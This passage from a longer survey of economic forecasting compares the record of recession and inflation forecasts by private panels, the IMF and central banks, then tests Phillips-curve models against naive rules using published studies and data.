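Earlier work had found the same. In *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts*, Loungani (2000) studied the consensus for 1989 to 1998 and concluded that "the record of failure to predict recessions is virtually unblemished". In a newspaper article that year, *The Arcane Art of Predicting Recessions*, Loungani (2000) wrote that two out of 60 recessions had been predicted a year ahead. In *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn*, Loungani and Trehan (2002) used data to 1999 and found that the consensus had missed 70 of 72 recessions in April of the year before, and had caught 50 by October of the recession year. The later study is only partly independent confirmation, since it includes most of the same decade.

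### Before and after 2008

The consensus forecast did somewhat better from 2008 onwards. By April of the preceding year, it had predicted none of the 70 earlier recessions and five of the 83 later ones. By April of the recession year itself, it had predicted 36% of the earlier recessions and 71% of the later ones.

Much of this improvement may come from the kind of recession that occurred. Forty of the 83 fell in 2009, during a financial crisis that hit most of the world and was obvious by April of that year. Ahir and Loungani (2014) counted 62 recessions in 2008 and 2009 in their own sample, and found that the consensus had predicted none of them by September of the year before. Other recessions in the later period continued slumps that were already under way, as in Greece, where the economy shrank every year from 2008 to 2013. The 153 recessions therefore provide far fewer than 153 independent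 tests of forecasting ability.

Forecasters were also poor at predicting which recessions would continue. An and Loungani (2020), in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, examined the forecasts the IMF made during 436 recessions from 1990 to 2019. Output recovered the next year in 291 cases, and in April of the recession year the IMF had predicted 269 of these recoveries. It had predicted only 13 of the 145 recessions that went on into a second year. Its April forecasts were therefore right in 282 cases, fewer than the 291 it would have got right by always predicting recovery. Its October forecasts were right in 298. Forecasts of recovery thus have a good record mainly because most recessions last only a year.

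### Booms

An and colleagues defined a boom as a year in which growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average, and found 175 of them. Forecasts for boom years started near their usual level the year before and began to rise around the middle of that earlier year. In December of the boom year, they were still about 1.5 percentage points too low, whereas forecasts for recession years nearly matched actual growth by December.

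Forecasters therefore miss large departures from normal growth in both directions, which counts against the idea that they simply avoid giving bad news. A better explanation may be that most models' forecasts tend to return to an average. An and colleagues consider this explanation but also allow that forecasters may be slow to revise their views.

### What a growth forecast implies about risk

It is tempting to conclude from five hits in 153 that forecasters saw no danger. But a central forecast is usually an average over possible outcomes, and such an average turns negative only when a recession is quite likely. Suppose growth next year will be either +3% or −3%, and the probability of the bad outcome is p. The average is

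expected growth = 3 × (1 − p) − 3 × p = 3 − 6p.

This average is negative only if the recession risk, p, is above 50%. At the usual risk of 12%, the forecast is 2.3%. If the forecaster sees the risk rise to 40%, more than three times its normal level, the forecast falls to 0.6%. If a recession then arrives, the forecast counts as a miss, although the forecaster had rightly become much more worried. For a milder recession, with a bad outcome of −1%, the average is negative only if p is above 75%.

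The large errors also don't prove that the forecasts were biased. In the same example, a forecaster who knows only the 12% risk predicts 2.3% every year. The error is −5.3 points in a recession and +0.7 points in other years, so the errors average zero over all years. Forecasters will look too optimistic if we select only the recession years afterwards, for the same reason that scoring only crises favours forecasters who are always pessimistic.

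The average forecasts are more informative than the number of recessions correctly predicted. Forecasts for recession years started very close to the average for all years and began to fall only around the middle of the year before. If forecasters had seen a 40% risk of recession before then, their forecasts would have been well below normal, by 1.7 points in the example. So early in the year before a recession, forecasters had almost no idea which economies were about to shrink.

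### Probability forecasts

Forecasters can express the risk of a recession as a probability, such as 40%. Panelists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters have done this since 1968. Each quarter they estimate the probability of a fall in real GDP for the current quarter and for each of the next four. The Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index* reports their average estimate for the quarter after the survey. That estimate was 32% in February 2001, and a recession began the next month.

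Lahiri and Wang (2006), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, scored the panel's average probabilities from late 1968 to mid-2004. GDP fell in 20 of those quarters, or 14%. They compared the forecasts with a constant probability of 14%:

skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts ÷ Brier score of the constant).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who does no better than the constant scores 0.

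| Quarters ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability when GDP fell (%) | 56 | 38 | 26 | 19 | 18 |
| Average probability when GDP did not fall (%) | 14 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| Skill score | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.002 | −0.05 |

The panel gave useful warnings for the current quarter and the next one. Four quarters ahead, the average probability it gave for a fall in GDP was the same whether or not GDP fell. The forecasts at every horizon passed the calibration tests, but a constant forecast of 14% would have passed them too.

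The constant benefits from hindsight, but later studies had similar results. Lahiri and Wang (2013), in *Evaluating probability forecasts for GDP declines using alternative methodologies*, found significant skill only up to two quarters ahead. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), which used forecasts up to 2019, found that forecasts made four quarters ahead had virtually no ability to distinguish quarters when GDP fell from other quarters.

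The SPF's growth forecasts were less informative about recessions. An analysis from George Washington University found that the panel's average growth forecast one year ahead was never negative between 1968 and 2019. *Predicting Economic Recessions Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) reports that the forecasts made three quarters ahead explain only 4% to 5% of the variation in growth. Asking forecasters for probabilities thus reveals short-horizon warnings that a growth forecast would hide, but it does not reveal any foresight a year ahead.

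### The recession that was forecast for 2023

In late 2022 forecasters made the opposite mistake. As the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to bring down inflation, the SPF panel put the chance of a fall in US output in the first quarter of 2023 at 47.2%. This was the highest since the second quarter of 2009, according to Yardeni QuickTakes in *The Most Widely Anticipated Recession Ever*. Most big banks went further and forecast a recession, according to Mouynes (2026) in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*.

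No recession came, and US output grew by 2.9% in 2023 (Moeller, 2025, *NABE Projects Moderate GDP Growth in 2026 & Slower Inflation*). The economy does not seem to have had an unnoticed recession either. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) applied a classifier estimated on data up to 2021 and found essentially no sign of a recession at any time from 2022 to 2025.

The banks that predicted a recession were wrong. The SPF's figure is harder to judge, because an event with a probability of 47% fails to happen slightly more often than not. Its Brier penalty is 0.22, against 0.02 for a forecast of 14%, but one quarter is far too little evidence to show that the panel was badly calibrated. The panel's growth forecasts were also too pessimistic. The Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) reported a forecast of 2.3% for 2023. Three months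 later, the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters See Slower Growth* (2022) reported a cut to 1.3%, which was further from the outcome.

The Bank of England was even more pessimistic about the UK. In November 2022 it projected that output would fall from the second half of 2022 until the middle of 2024, assuming, as financial markets then did, that its interest rate would peak at about 5.25%. Output instead roughly stagnated in 2023, with a slight dip in the second half, and was growing again by early 2024. The interest rate did reach 5.25%, so the assumed peak cannot explain the error. But wholesale gas prices fell much faster than markets had expected, so households and firms were squeezed less than the Bank had projected.

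These episodes fall outside the sample of An and colleagues, which ends in 2014, and are a reason to doubt that false alarms are always as rare as they were in that sample. Forecasters rarely predict recessions a year ahead, but when a visible threat such as a sharp rise in interest rates leads many of them to predict one, they can all be wrong.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, professional forecasters expected the US economy to grow by 2.1% in 2025 (Gascon and Martorana, 2024, *Professional Forecasters' Past Performance and the 2025 Economic Outlook*). A year later, Gascon (2025) called the forecasts for 2025 "rather accurate" in *Revisiting Professional Forecasters' Past Performance and the Outlook for 2026*. *How Good Were 2025 Forecasts?*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, reached a similar conclusion, as growth was on course to slightly exceed a forecast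 of 2.0%. But growth in 2025 was ordinary, and a constant forecast of about 2% would have been just as accurate.

Forecasts for 2026 changed more. The SPF panel's median forecast of US growth rose from 1.8% in the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025) to 2.5% in the *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026). It then fell to 2.2% in the second quarter and 2.1% in the third, according to the *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026). The IMF's October forecast was 2.3%. If that is about right, the SPF's late-2025 forecast was half a point too low, a small error compared with those in recession years.

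ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that in October the IMF expected world growth of 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025. In a survey published in January, 53% of chief economists had expected global conditions to weaken over the coming year, according to the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists Perceive Relative Resilience but Remain Concerned about Asset Prices* (2026). A scorecard would count the majority as right about the direction, but the slowdown came partly from the Iran war and the jump in oil prices, and the war had not begun when they answered.

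Late in 2026, most US forecasters did not expect a recession soon. Chinn's *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (2026) reports that the survey pointed to continued growth and a low probability of a fall in output. In a survey of macroeconomists by the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School, described in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), the most common answer for the start of the next recession was 2029 or later. Respondents thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause. Pringle's *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (2026), however, reports a warning from the consultancy Oxford Economics that the boom was building up risks and that the economy appeared to be late in its cycle.

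The past record suggests that a low probability of a fall in output in the next quarter or two is somewhat useful, but that the more distant figures are of very little use. In August 2026 the SPF panel gave a 20.8% chance that output would fall in the third quarter of 2027. That is close to the panel's average four quarters ahead in Lahiri and Wang's sample, which was 18% whether or not output then fell. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone can predict the date of a recession as far ahead as 2029 or later.

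### What the scorecards leave open

An and colleagues list three possible reasons why forecasters miss recessions, which may all be true at once, but say that explaining the failure is beyond their paper. Forecasters may lack the information, because data are late, models are weak or the causes of recessions are unpredictable. They may lack the incentive to predict a recession, because a false alarm harms them more than a miss. Or they may hold on to their earlier views.

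Forecasters seem to miss recessions for different reasons. In late August 1990, a month into a US recession, the Federal Reserve's chair Alan Greenspan told colleagues that those who thought one had begun were "reasonably certain to be wrong". He may have had bad or late data about the present, or he may have misread good data. Loungani and Trehan suggest that US output might not have fallen in 2001 without the attacks of 11 September, which no economic model could have foreseen. But when An and colleagues left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, the forecasts for the rest were about as bad, so unforeseeable crises do not explain all the failures.

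Private and official forecasts match closely, even though a bank's economists and the IMF's staff answer to different people. Loungani points out that this doesn't rule out incentives as a source of error. The two groups read each other's forecasts, and in many countries both rely heavily on the government's, so they could share an error that began with only one of them.

Data revisions can also change the list of recessions. In about one in six of the 153 recessions, output fell by half a percent or less, and a later revision could erase a fall that small.

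To find out why a forecast was wrong, an evaluator would have to rerun it with one thing changed, for example by using final data instead of early estimates or by leaving out the forecasters' adjustments to the model's output. Bank of England staff could do part of this for COMPASS because they had the model and the assumptions behind each official forecast. A consensus figure averages forecasts from many institutions, each using its own models and judgment, so an evaluator cannot recover any one model's prediction from the published number.

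## The record of published forecasts on inflation

Forecasters have a better early record on inflation than on recessions. In the early 1980s, the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised interest rates steeply to end a long period of high inflation. Its staff predicted the sharp fall in inflation that followed, but commercial forecasters did not.

### The Federal Reserve staff's early advantage

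Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, found that the staff knew more about future inflation than private forecasters did. They took forecasts made up to 1991 and fitted the line

private forecaster's error = intercept + slope × (Greenbook forecast − private forecast).

A slope of 0 would mean that the Greenbook, the staff's forecast, contained nothing useful to a private forecaster. A slope of 1 would mean that anyone who had both forecasts should ignore the private one. In that case, if a private forecaster predicted 6% and the Greenbook 5%, inflation would average about 5%.

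Most of the slopes in the working-paper version, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (1996), lie between 1 and 1.5 for horizons beyond the current quarter. They stay close to 1 when the sample excludes late 1979 to 1984, so the Volcker disinflation alone does not explain the result. Earlier access to data does not explain it either, because the Fed staff kept their advantage even when Romer and Romer paired each private forecast with a Greenbook from the month before. They concluded that the Fed, which spends far more on forecasting than any private firm, was better at interpreting the same information.

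The advantage faded once inflation settled down. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (D'Agostino and Whelan, 2007) compared the Greenbook with the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) up to 2001. From 1992 onwards, the Greenbook added nothing significant to the SPF's forecasts of inflation a year ahead. Both also became less accurate relative to a naive rule, which predicts that inflation will equal its average over the past four quarters. The SPF did worse than this rule at every horizon beyond the current quarter, and the Greenbook was no longer significantly better.

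Yet forecast errors became smaller over the same period. The explanation lies in how inflation itself behaved. D’Agostino and Whelan estimate that its persistence from one quarter to the next fell from 0.84 in 1974–91 to 0.32 in 1992–2001. If inflation follows a simple autoregression, the share of its variation that anyone can predict h quarters ahead is

predictable share = persistence^(2h).

This share fell from 71% to 10% for forecasts one quarter ahead, and from 25% to almost zero for forecasts four quarters ahead. In the 1970s and 1980s inflation moved in long swings, which a skilled forecaster had a chance of predicting. In the 1990s it fluctuated briefly around a low average, so a forecaster with no skill could have made small errors by predicting the average every time. A good record in one of these periods is therefore weak evidence of how the same forecaster would do in the other.

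D’Agostino and Whelan also suspect that the staff once had inside knowledge of how much inflation the Fed would tolerate. That knowledge became less valuable as the Fed became more open, starting in 1994, when it began to announce its interest rate decisions. Romer and Romer had doubted this explanation because the staff were already ahead at horizons of one or two quarters, too soon for interest rates to affect inflation. But the staff later lost their lead in forecasts a year ahead, where knowing the Fed's intentions would help most. They kept it for the current quarter, where a large team of specialists helps most. Inside knowledge therefore probably explains at least part of their early lead.

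### The surge of 2021 to 2022 in Britain

In January 2026 the Bank of England published the typical errors of its own inflation forecasts. The table gives the RMSEs in percentage points.

| Horizon | 2015–19 | 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| One year ahead | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| Two years ahead | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| Three years ahead | 0.5 | 4.8 |

The Bank continued to estimate current inflation well, but the errors in its forecasts a year ahead became about six times as large. In August 2021 it expected inflation to peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and then drift back towards the 2% target by the end of 2023. Inflation instead reached 11.1% in October 2022 and averaged 10.8% over that quarter, 8.2 percentage points above the August 2021 forecast.

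To find out why, Bank staff ran what they call a counterfactual. They took the August 2021 forecast, replaced the assumed energy prices with the prices that actually followed, and used a model to work out how much higher the inflation forecast would have been. This splits the error into two parts:

forecast error = effect of wrong inputs + remainder.

Wholesale gas prices rose by more than 600% over 2021 and 2022. The Bank's forecast used a price path taken from financial markets, which was 77% below the actual price by the third quarter of 2022. Using the actual energy prices raises the inflation forecast for the end of 2022 by about 4 percentage points, which removes half of the error.

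This figure depends on how strongly the model responds to energy prices. If the response is too weak, the calculation attributes too little of the error to energy. For this step, staff used the 2025 version of COMPASS rather than the 2021 version of their models, and they had improved its treatment of energy after studying the same surge. The result is a reasonable estimate of energy's effect on inflation, but it doesn't show that the Bank would have predicted those 4 points in 2021 if it had known the future price of gas.

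The Bank attributes most of the other half to the prices of goods from abroad, which rose as shipping and production failed to keep up with demand after the pandemic. Under the usual assumptions about how foreign prices feed into British ones, the unexpected part of the rise adds almost 1 point to inflation. Firms also passed on their costs faster and more fully than those assumptions allow, perhaps because costs rose for almost every company at once, and staff add another 2 points for this. They base this second figure on a study of the components of consumer prices, mainly goods, and not on a model run. The first point therefore came from a wrong input, while the other 2 arose because the Bank's models understated the effect of foreign prices on British ones.

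The three amounts add up to about 7 of the 8.2 points. The true gap is larger, because the Bank raised its interest rate by 5.15 points instead of the 0.45 assumed in the August 2021 forecast, and this held inflation down. The models' linear form may account for part of the rest.

### Inflation that lasted longer than the shocks

Wrong inputs explain much less of the Bank of England's errors in forecasts made since August 2021. Inflation two years later was on average nearly 2 percentage points higher than the Bank had predicted, and wage growth nearly 3 points higher. Bank staff reran these forecasts with the actual paths of energy prices, interest rates, the exchange rate and government budgets, this time using the models in use at the time of the forecasts, and the inflation errors hardly shrank. For forecasts made between November 2021 and August 2022, correcting the energy prices makes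 the errors harder to explain, because wholesale energy became cheaper than the Bank had assumed, which should have left inflation below the forecasts.

The Bank's main explanation is that the first rise in prices led to a second, as workers came to expect higher inflation and won larger pay rises, and firms passed on the cost. A model by Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, which Bank economists adapted to Britain, suggests that this added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. In earlier tests by Bank staff, the forecasts also appeared to have understated how much wage growth raises inflation two to three years later, which fits this account. The Bank calls such tests indicative because the results are sensitive to the choice of years. It also considers a second explanation, a structural break, meaning a lasting change in how firms and workers set prices and pay. There is not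 yet enough data to tell the two explanations apart, because only five of the forecasts made since August 2021 were old enough to score three years ahead, and the periods they cover overlap.

### What the IMF and the ECB missed

Britain's experience was not unusual. Koch and Noureldin (2023), in *How We Missed the Inflation Surge*, found that world inflation in 2021 was 1.7 points higher than the IMF had forecast that January. For 2022 the gap was 3.2 points, though they used the IMF's October forecast in place of the actual full-year figure, which was not yet out. From 2010 to 2019 the average error had been −0.1 points.

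The first large errors came before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They also affected core inflation, so food and energy cannot have been the only cause. Koch and Noureldin compared countries to see what went with a larger core inflation error in 2021, and found four factors:

- *A stronger recovery than forecast.* Each extra point of unexpected growth went with an extra 0.4 points of unexpected core inflation. The Phillips curve from before the pandemic implied only 0.15.
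- *Demand that strained supply chains.* They counted a delay in deliveries as demand-driven if new orders rose at the same time, and as supply-driven if orders fell. Errors were larger where demand caused more of the strain.
- *A shift in spending from services to goods*, which they measured by how fast goods prices rose compared with the prices of services.
- *Tight labour markets*, with many vacancies for each unemployed person.

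These explanations show what forecasters would have needed to know, but they use information from 2021 and later, so they don't show that forecasters ignored evidence they had. The last three also rest on small groups of 17 to 30 countries, and their effects may overlap because each factor was examined separately.

One possible cause of the inflation forecast errors was public before the forecasts came out. By the end of 2020, governments had announced the size of their pandemic support for households and firms. Among 34 advanced economies, extra support worth 10% of GDP was associated with a core inflation error 0.7 percentage points larger. If forecasters had fully used this information, their errors would not have been linked to the size of the support. But the link disappears when Koch and Noureldin leave out Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, so the evidence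 is weak for advanced economies in general. They also found that larger support did not lead to larger errors in the growth forecasts. Forecasters seem to have judged the boost to spending about right but overestimated how easily supply could keep up.

The European Central Bank (ECB) published its own analysis of its forecast errors in April 2022 and blamed mainly energy prices, Koch and Noureldin report. The two accounts are compatible because the ECB looked at headline inflation, and errors in core inflation were smaller in the euro area than in Britain or the United States. The ECB's analysis also came too early to cover most of the surge.

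### Shared errors and what they excuse

*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), the official review, compared the Bank with six other central banks. The table shows the RMSE of inflation forecasts one year ahead for all of them except the Federal Reserve, which publishes its forecasts on a different timetable. It also includes the average private forecast for Britain from Consensus Economics.

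| Forecaster | 2015–19 | Early 2020 to early 2021 | Mid-2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| Private consensus for Britain | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |
| ECB | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |

The forecast errors of the Bank of England and the private consensus have a correlation of 0.97. Bernanke takes this as evidence that global shocks mattered more than anything particular to the Bank, and concludes that unusually large errors were probably inevitable.

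Buiter and Rahbari (2024) are not satisfied with this kind of defence. They argue that the prevailing models are of little use if they work only when the economy is fairly stable. Forecasts matter least in stable times, since a naive rule would do almost as well.

Bernanke's comparison shows that the Bank of England forecast no worse than its peers, but central banks use similar models and read one another's forecasts, so they could all have made the same mistake. Bernanke accepts this possibility, saying that any deficiencies in method were common to central banks. The long persistence of British inflation is better evidence of a flaw in the method, because the forecasts stayed too low even after staff had corrected the main inputs. However, none of the rival models that the Bank tested would have done clearly better, so the fault does not lie with one type of model.

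Buiter and Rahbari doubt that inflation forecasting has become worse. The IMF's typical error was 2.5 times its 2010–19 level in 2021 and five times that level in 2022, but the changes in inflation were 2.6 and 7.1 times as large as before. Relative to the change in inflation, the error was therefore about the same in 2021 as in the 2010s and about 30% smaller in 2022. However, the errors of someone who always predicted no change would also grow in step with the changes in inflation, so this pattern is little evidence of skill. The small errors of the 2010s were probably due more to calm conditions than to skill. The 2022 figure also makes the IMF's forecasts look better than they were, because much of the rise in inflation was already visible by January of that year.

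Several critics point to the assumption that inflation returns to target largely by itself. In many models this happens because households and firms have "anchored" expectations, meaning they keep expecting inflation near the target whatever the current rate. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* suggests that too much faith in anchoring led the Bank to treat the surge as temporary. NIESR's *Why Did US Inflation Forecasts Fail?* (2023) recommends that purely statistical models leave out the constant, the term that pulls their forecasts back to a fixed average. That would have improved forecasts in 2021, but it would make them worse when inflation does return to a stable average.

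Bernanke recommended that the Bank model expectations from data and stop assuming that long-term expectations are always anchored. He also wanted its models to let prices and wages push each other up, and warned against building each forecast by making small changes to the last one. He argued that staff had been using judgment to cover up problems in their models, which could delay the discovery that the economy had changed.

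### The fall in inflation

After underestimating the rise in inflation, some forecasters underestimated how fast it would fall. In June 2023 the median Fed policymaker expected core inflation, measured by the Fed's preferred price index for personal consumption, to be 3.9% in the fourth quarter. Buiter and Rahbari report that it was 3.2%. Even the lowest of the policymakers' projections, made only months before the quarter began, was 3.6%.

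The Bank of England made a larger mistake in the same direction. Bernanke shows that at one point in 2023 inflation was more than 2 percentage points below the Bank's forecast of a year earlier, while the private consensus was close to the outcome. The Bank probably missed because its central forecast in August 2022, when gas prices were near their peak, assumed that energy would stay expensive. It had also prepared a scenario in which energy prices fell as financial markets expected, and it made that path its central assumption in November, but prices then fell even faster.

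British forecasts from this period were wrong in both directions. Some overestimated inflation in 2023 because they assumed that energy would stay expensive. Forecasts for two and three years ahead were mostly too low because growth in wages and other prices slowed less than the Bank of England had expected. Averaging the errors over all horizons would hide both mistakes.

### Forecasts that equal the target

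Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless—Or Worse*, examined the inflation projections of the Fed's interest rate committee rather than the staff forecasts that Romer and Romer studied. They found that the committee's median projections for two and three years ahead are always almost exactly 2%, the Fed's target. They interpret these projections as showing where policymakers want inflation to go. At worst, they argue, presenting an aim as a forecast hides how uncertain inflation is and what the Fed would do if lowering it conflicted with its other goal, high employment.

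Other central banks do much the same. In *A Snapshot of Central Bank (Two Year) Forecasting*, Goodhart and Pradhan (2023) found that the Bank of England's two-year forecasts averaged 2.01% from 1997 to the 2008 financial crisis and 2.00% from 2011 to 2019. When inflation swung widely after 2020, the Fed's two-year forecasts bunched even more tightly, at around 2.1%.

Charles Goodhart, who joined the Bank of England's first Monetary Policy Committee in 1997, saw the committee's job as setting interest rates so that inflation would be back at target in about two years. Publishing an above-target forecast of 3% for that date would have meant that the committee believed its own policy was wrong. Goodhart and Pradhan reject the idea that central banks knowingly publish false forecasts, because hundreds of experts worked on them over decades and someone would have revealed it.

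The projections are therefore a statement of intent, but they can still be good or bad forecasts. The 2% target predicted average inflation well for a long time, since British inflation averaged almost exactly 2% from the late 1990s to the autumn of 2022. But a constant forecast cannot predict the ups and downs around that average, and could not do so even if policy worked perfectly.

The Bank of England's forecasts after the 2008 crisis show that departing from the 2% inflation target can make a forecast less accurate. Between late 2008 and the autumn of 2010, the Bank feared that inflation would stay low and forecast rates of between 0.5% and 1.6% two years ahead. Actual inflation was between 2.2% and 4.1%. Goodhart and Pradhan list eight of these forecasts, which were too low by an average of 2.1 percentage points. Forecasting 2% each time would have reduced the average error to 1.2 points.

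A projection fixed at the target fails as a forecast when inflation stays away from it for years and policymakers have reason to expect this. Central banks can publish forecasts above target, as the ECB did in 2022. Its two-year forecasts rose through the year and ended it above 3%, while the Fed's stayed near 2%. Goodhart and Pradhan suspect that central banks rely too heavily on expectations to bring inflation back to target in normal times too, but they lacked the internal data to test this.

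Steil and Schuster also say that the Fed committee's forecasts are systematically less accurate than private ones. Buiter and Rahbari think that central banks' forecasts in general are no worse than private ones and perhaps slightly better. In Britain, central bank and private forecasts have been almost equally accurate.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The Bank of England's evaluation includes inflation figures up to the third quarter of 2025. By then the errors were well below their peak, but inflation still tended to exceed the forecasts made two and three years earlier. The errors from underestimating how long high inflation would last therefore continued well after energy prices had fallen.

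Conflict in the Middle East raised energy prices again in 2026, which led the Bank to raise its inflation projections. Nobody can fully assess the 2026 forecasts until the year's last figures are published.

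## Statistical and AI forecasts tested against naive rules

Published forecasts combine models with judgment, so their record does not show how well a statistical model forecasts on its own. To test that, economists run models on past data and compare their accuracy with that of a naive rule. In the best-known test of this kind, on US inflation, the naive rule was more accurate.

### A naive rule against the Phillips curve

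Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, tested whether unemployment helps to predict inflation. Their naive rule was

inflation over the next four quarters = inflation over the past four quarters.

The Phillips curves they tested predict changes in inflation. The simplest has the form

next year's inflation = past year's inflation − slope × (unemployment − natural rate),

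where the natural rate is the level of unemployment at which inflation stays steady. If the slope is zero, this equation turns into the naive rule. The contest therefore measures whether unemployment adds anything to what past inflation already reveals.

In older data, low unemployment clearly pointed to rising inflation. Clement (2001), in *The Magic's Gone*, a Minneapolis Fed account of the research, reports that inflation held steady from 1960 to 1983 when unemployment was about 6%. Unemployment of 4% pointed to a rise in inflation of about 1 percentage point over the following year. In data for 1984 to 1999, the same 4% pointed to a rise of only a quarter of a point.

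Atkeson and Ohanian tested three kinds of Phillips curve against the naive rule on inflation from 1984 to 1999. The textbook version uses only the latest unemployment rate. Another adds earlier values of unemployment and inflation, and the last replaces unemployment with an index built from 85 indicators of economic activity. Using different measures of consumer prices and different numbers of past values, they tested 264 versions in all. The best version's RMSE was 1% lower than the naive rule's, and the worst version's was 94% higher. The curves also did no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

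The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts, which were public only up to 1996, had a root mean squared error 1.01 times that of the naive rule. Atkeson and Ohanian concluded that economists should stop looking for better Phillips curve forecasting models.

The FRBSF Economic Letter (2002) lists several reasons why the curve might have shifted. A change in monetary policy can alter the inflation people expect, a change in the make-up of the workforce can move the natural rate, and faster productivity growth can weaken the link from wages to prices.

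### The result depends on period and horizon

Other economists soon confirmed the finding for the years after 1984 but not for earlier ones, as Stock and Watson recount in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*. Christopher Sims pointed out that the naive rule did badly from 1979 to 1983, when inflation rose and then fell steeply. Jonas Fisher and colleagues found that Phillips curves beat the rule from 1977 to 1984 and, for one price index, from 1993 to 2000. Their forecasts based on the activity index also got the direction of inflation right 60% to 70% of the time.

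Atkeson and Ohanian tested only forecasts for the year ahead. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, repeated the comparison over a longer period and at several horizons, using the GDP price index. The table gives RMSEs in percentage points, calculated from their results.

| Forecast | 1970–83: 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 1984–2004: 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
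|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past year's inflation | 2.40 | 1.95 | 2.38 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Autoregression | 1.72 | 1.89 | 2.38 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment | 1.59 | 1.77 | 1.86 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The Phillips curve was the most accurate of the three at every horizon in the earlier period. In the later period it still led slightly at one quarter but was clearly the worst at four and eight quarters, even though its four-quarter errors had more than halved. Stock and Watson say inflation had become both easier and harder to forecast, because errors were smaller whatever the method, but it was harder to do better than a simple rule.

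These comparisons rest on few independent observations. Stock and Watson note in their review that the years from 1990 to 2003 contain only 14 separate four-quarter periods. Todd Clark and Michael McCracken found that much of the Phillips curve's poor performance could have arisen by chance, even if the true relation had never changed. But Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan, who also used real-time data, found a sharp loss of predictive power after 1984. Stock and Watson leave the disagreement open.

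### Lasting and passing movements in inflation

To explain their table, Stock and Watson split inflation into two parts:

inflation = trend + passing disturbance

trend = last quarter's trend + lasting shock.

A passing disturbance affects inflation for one quarter, while a lasting shock shifts it for good. Neither kind is predictable in this model, so the best forecast for every future quarter is the current trend. But nobody can observe the trend directly. When inflation comes in higher than expected, the forecaster has to decide how much of the surprise will last:

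new trend estimate = old estimate + weight × (inflation − old estimate).

The weight is large when lasting shocks are large compared with passing ones. Stock and Watson's estimates imply a weight of 0.73 for 1960 to 1983 and 0.34 for 1984 to 2004. If the estimated trend is 2% and inflation is 4%, the forecast rises to about 3.5% with the first weight and to 2.7% with the second.

These weights explain why the naive rule did well only in the later period. Updating the trend every quarter amounts to taking a weighted average of past inflation. With the earlier period's weight of 0.73, the latest quarter counts for 73% of the forecast and the one before it for 20%. With the later period's weight of 0.34, the last four quarters count for 34%, 23%, 15% and 10%. The naive rule gives each of the four 25%, which is far from the earlier pattern but close to the later one, so it happened to be nearly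 ideal for the years Atkeson and Ohanian studied.

The change in the weight came almost entirely from the lasting shocks. Their standard deviation fell from 0.914 percentage points to 0.259, while that of the passing disturbances barely moved, from 0.66 to 0.61. For a forecast of average inflation over the next four quarters, a lasting shock in the first quarter affects all four, one in the second quarter affects three, and so on. Their contribution to the squared error is therefore

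(1² + 0.75² + 0.5² + 0.25²) × variance of lasting shocks = 1.875 × variance of lasting shocks,

which gives 1.57 for the earlier period and 0.13 for the later one. The table adds the other sources of error.

| Source of squared error, four quarters ahead | 1960–83 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging the current trend | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Lasting shocks still to come | 1.57 | 0.13 |
| Passing disturbances still to come | 0.11 | 0.09 |
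| Total | 1.99 | 0.35 |

The total fell by more than 80%, so even a simple forecaster made much smaller errors. But the part that a good economic model might explain shrank even more. On these figures, a model that predicted every lasting shock would have cut the RMSE by 54% in the earlier period but by only 21% in the later one. A real model predicts far less, and errors in estimating its coefficients can easily cancel out its small advantage.

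The Phillips curve may therefore have still held but had less to explain. Stock and Watson found clearer signs of change in the coefficients on past inflation than in those on unemployment. They also found that, after accounting for past inflation, the unemployment gap calculated in hindsight explained 15% of the quarterly change in inflation before 1984 and 12% afterwards. When the gap was calculated only from earlier data, as a forecaster would have to do, the share fell from 10% to 4%. Much of the predictive power was lost because slack is hard to measure at the time.

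In the full version of the model, the sizes of both kinds of shock drift from quarter to quarter:

log variance this quarter = log variance last quarter + random change.

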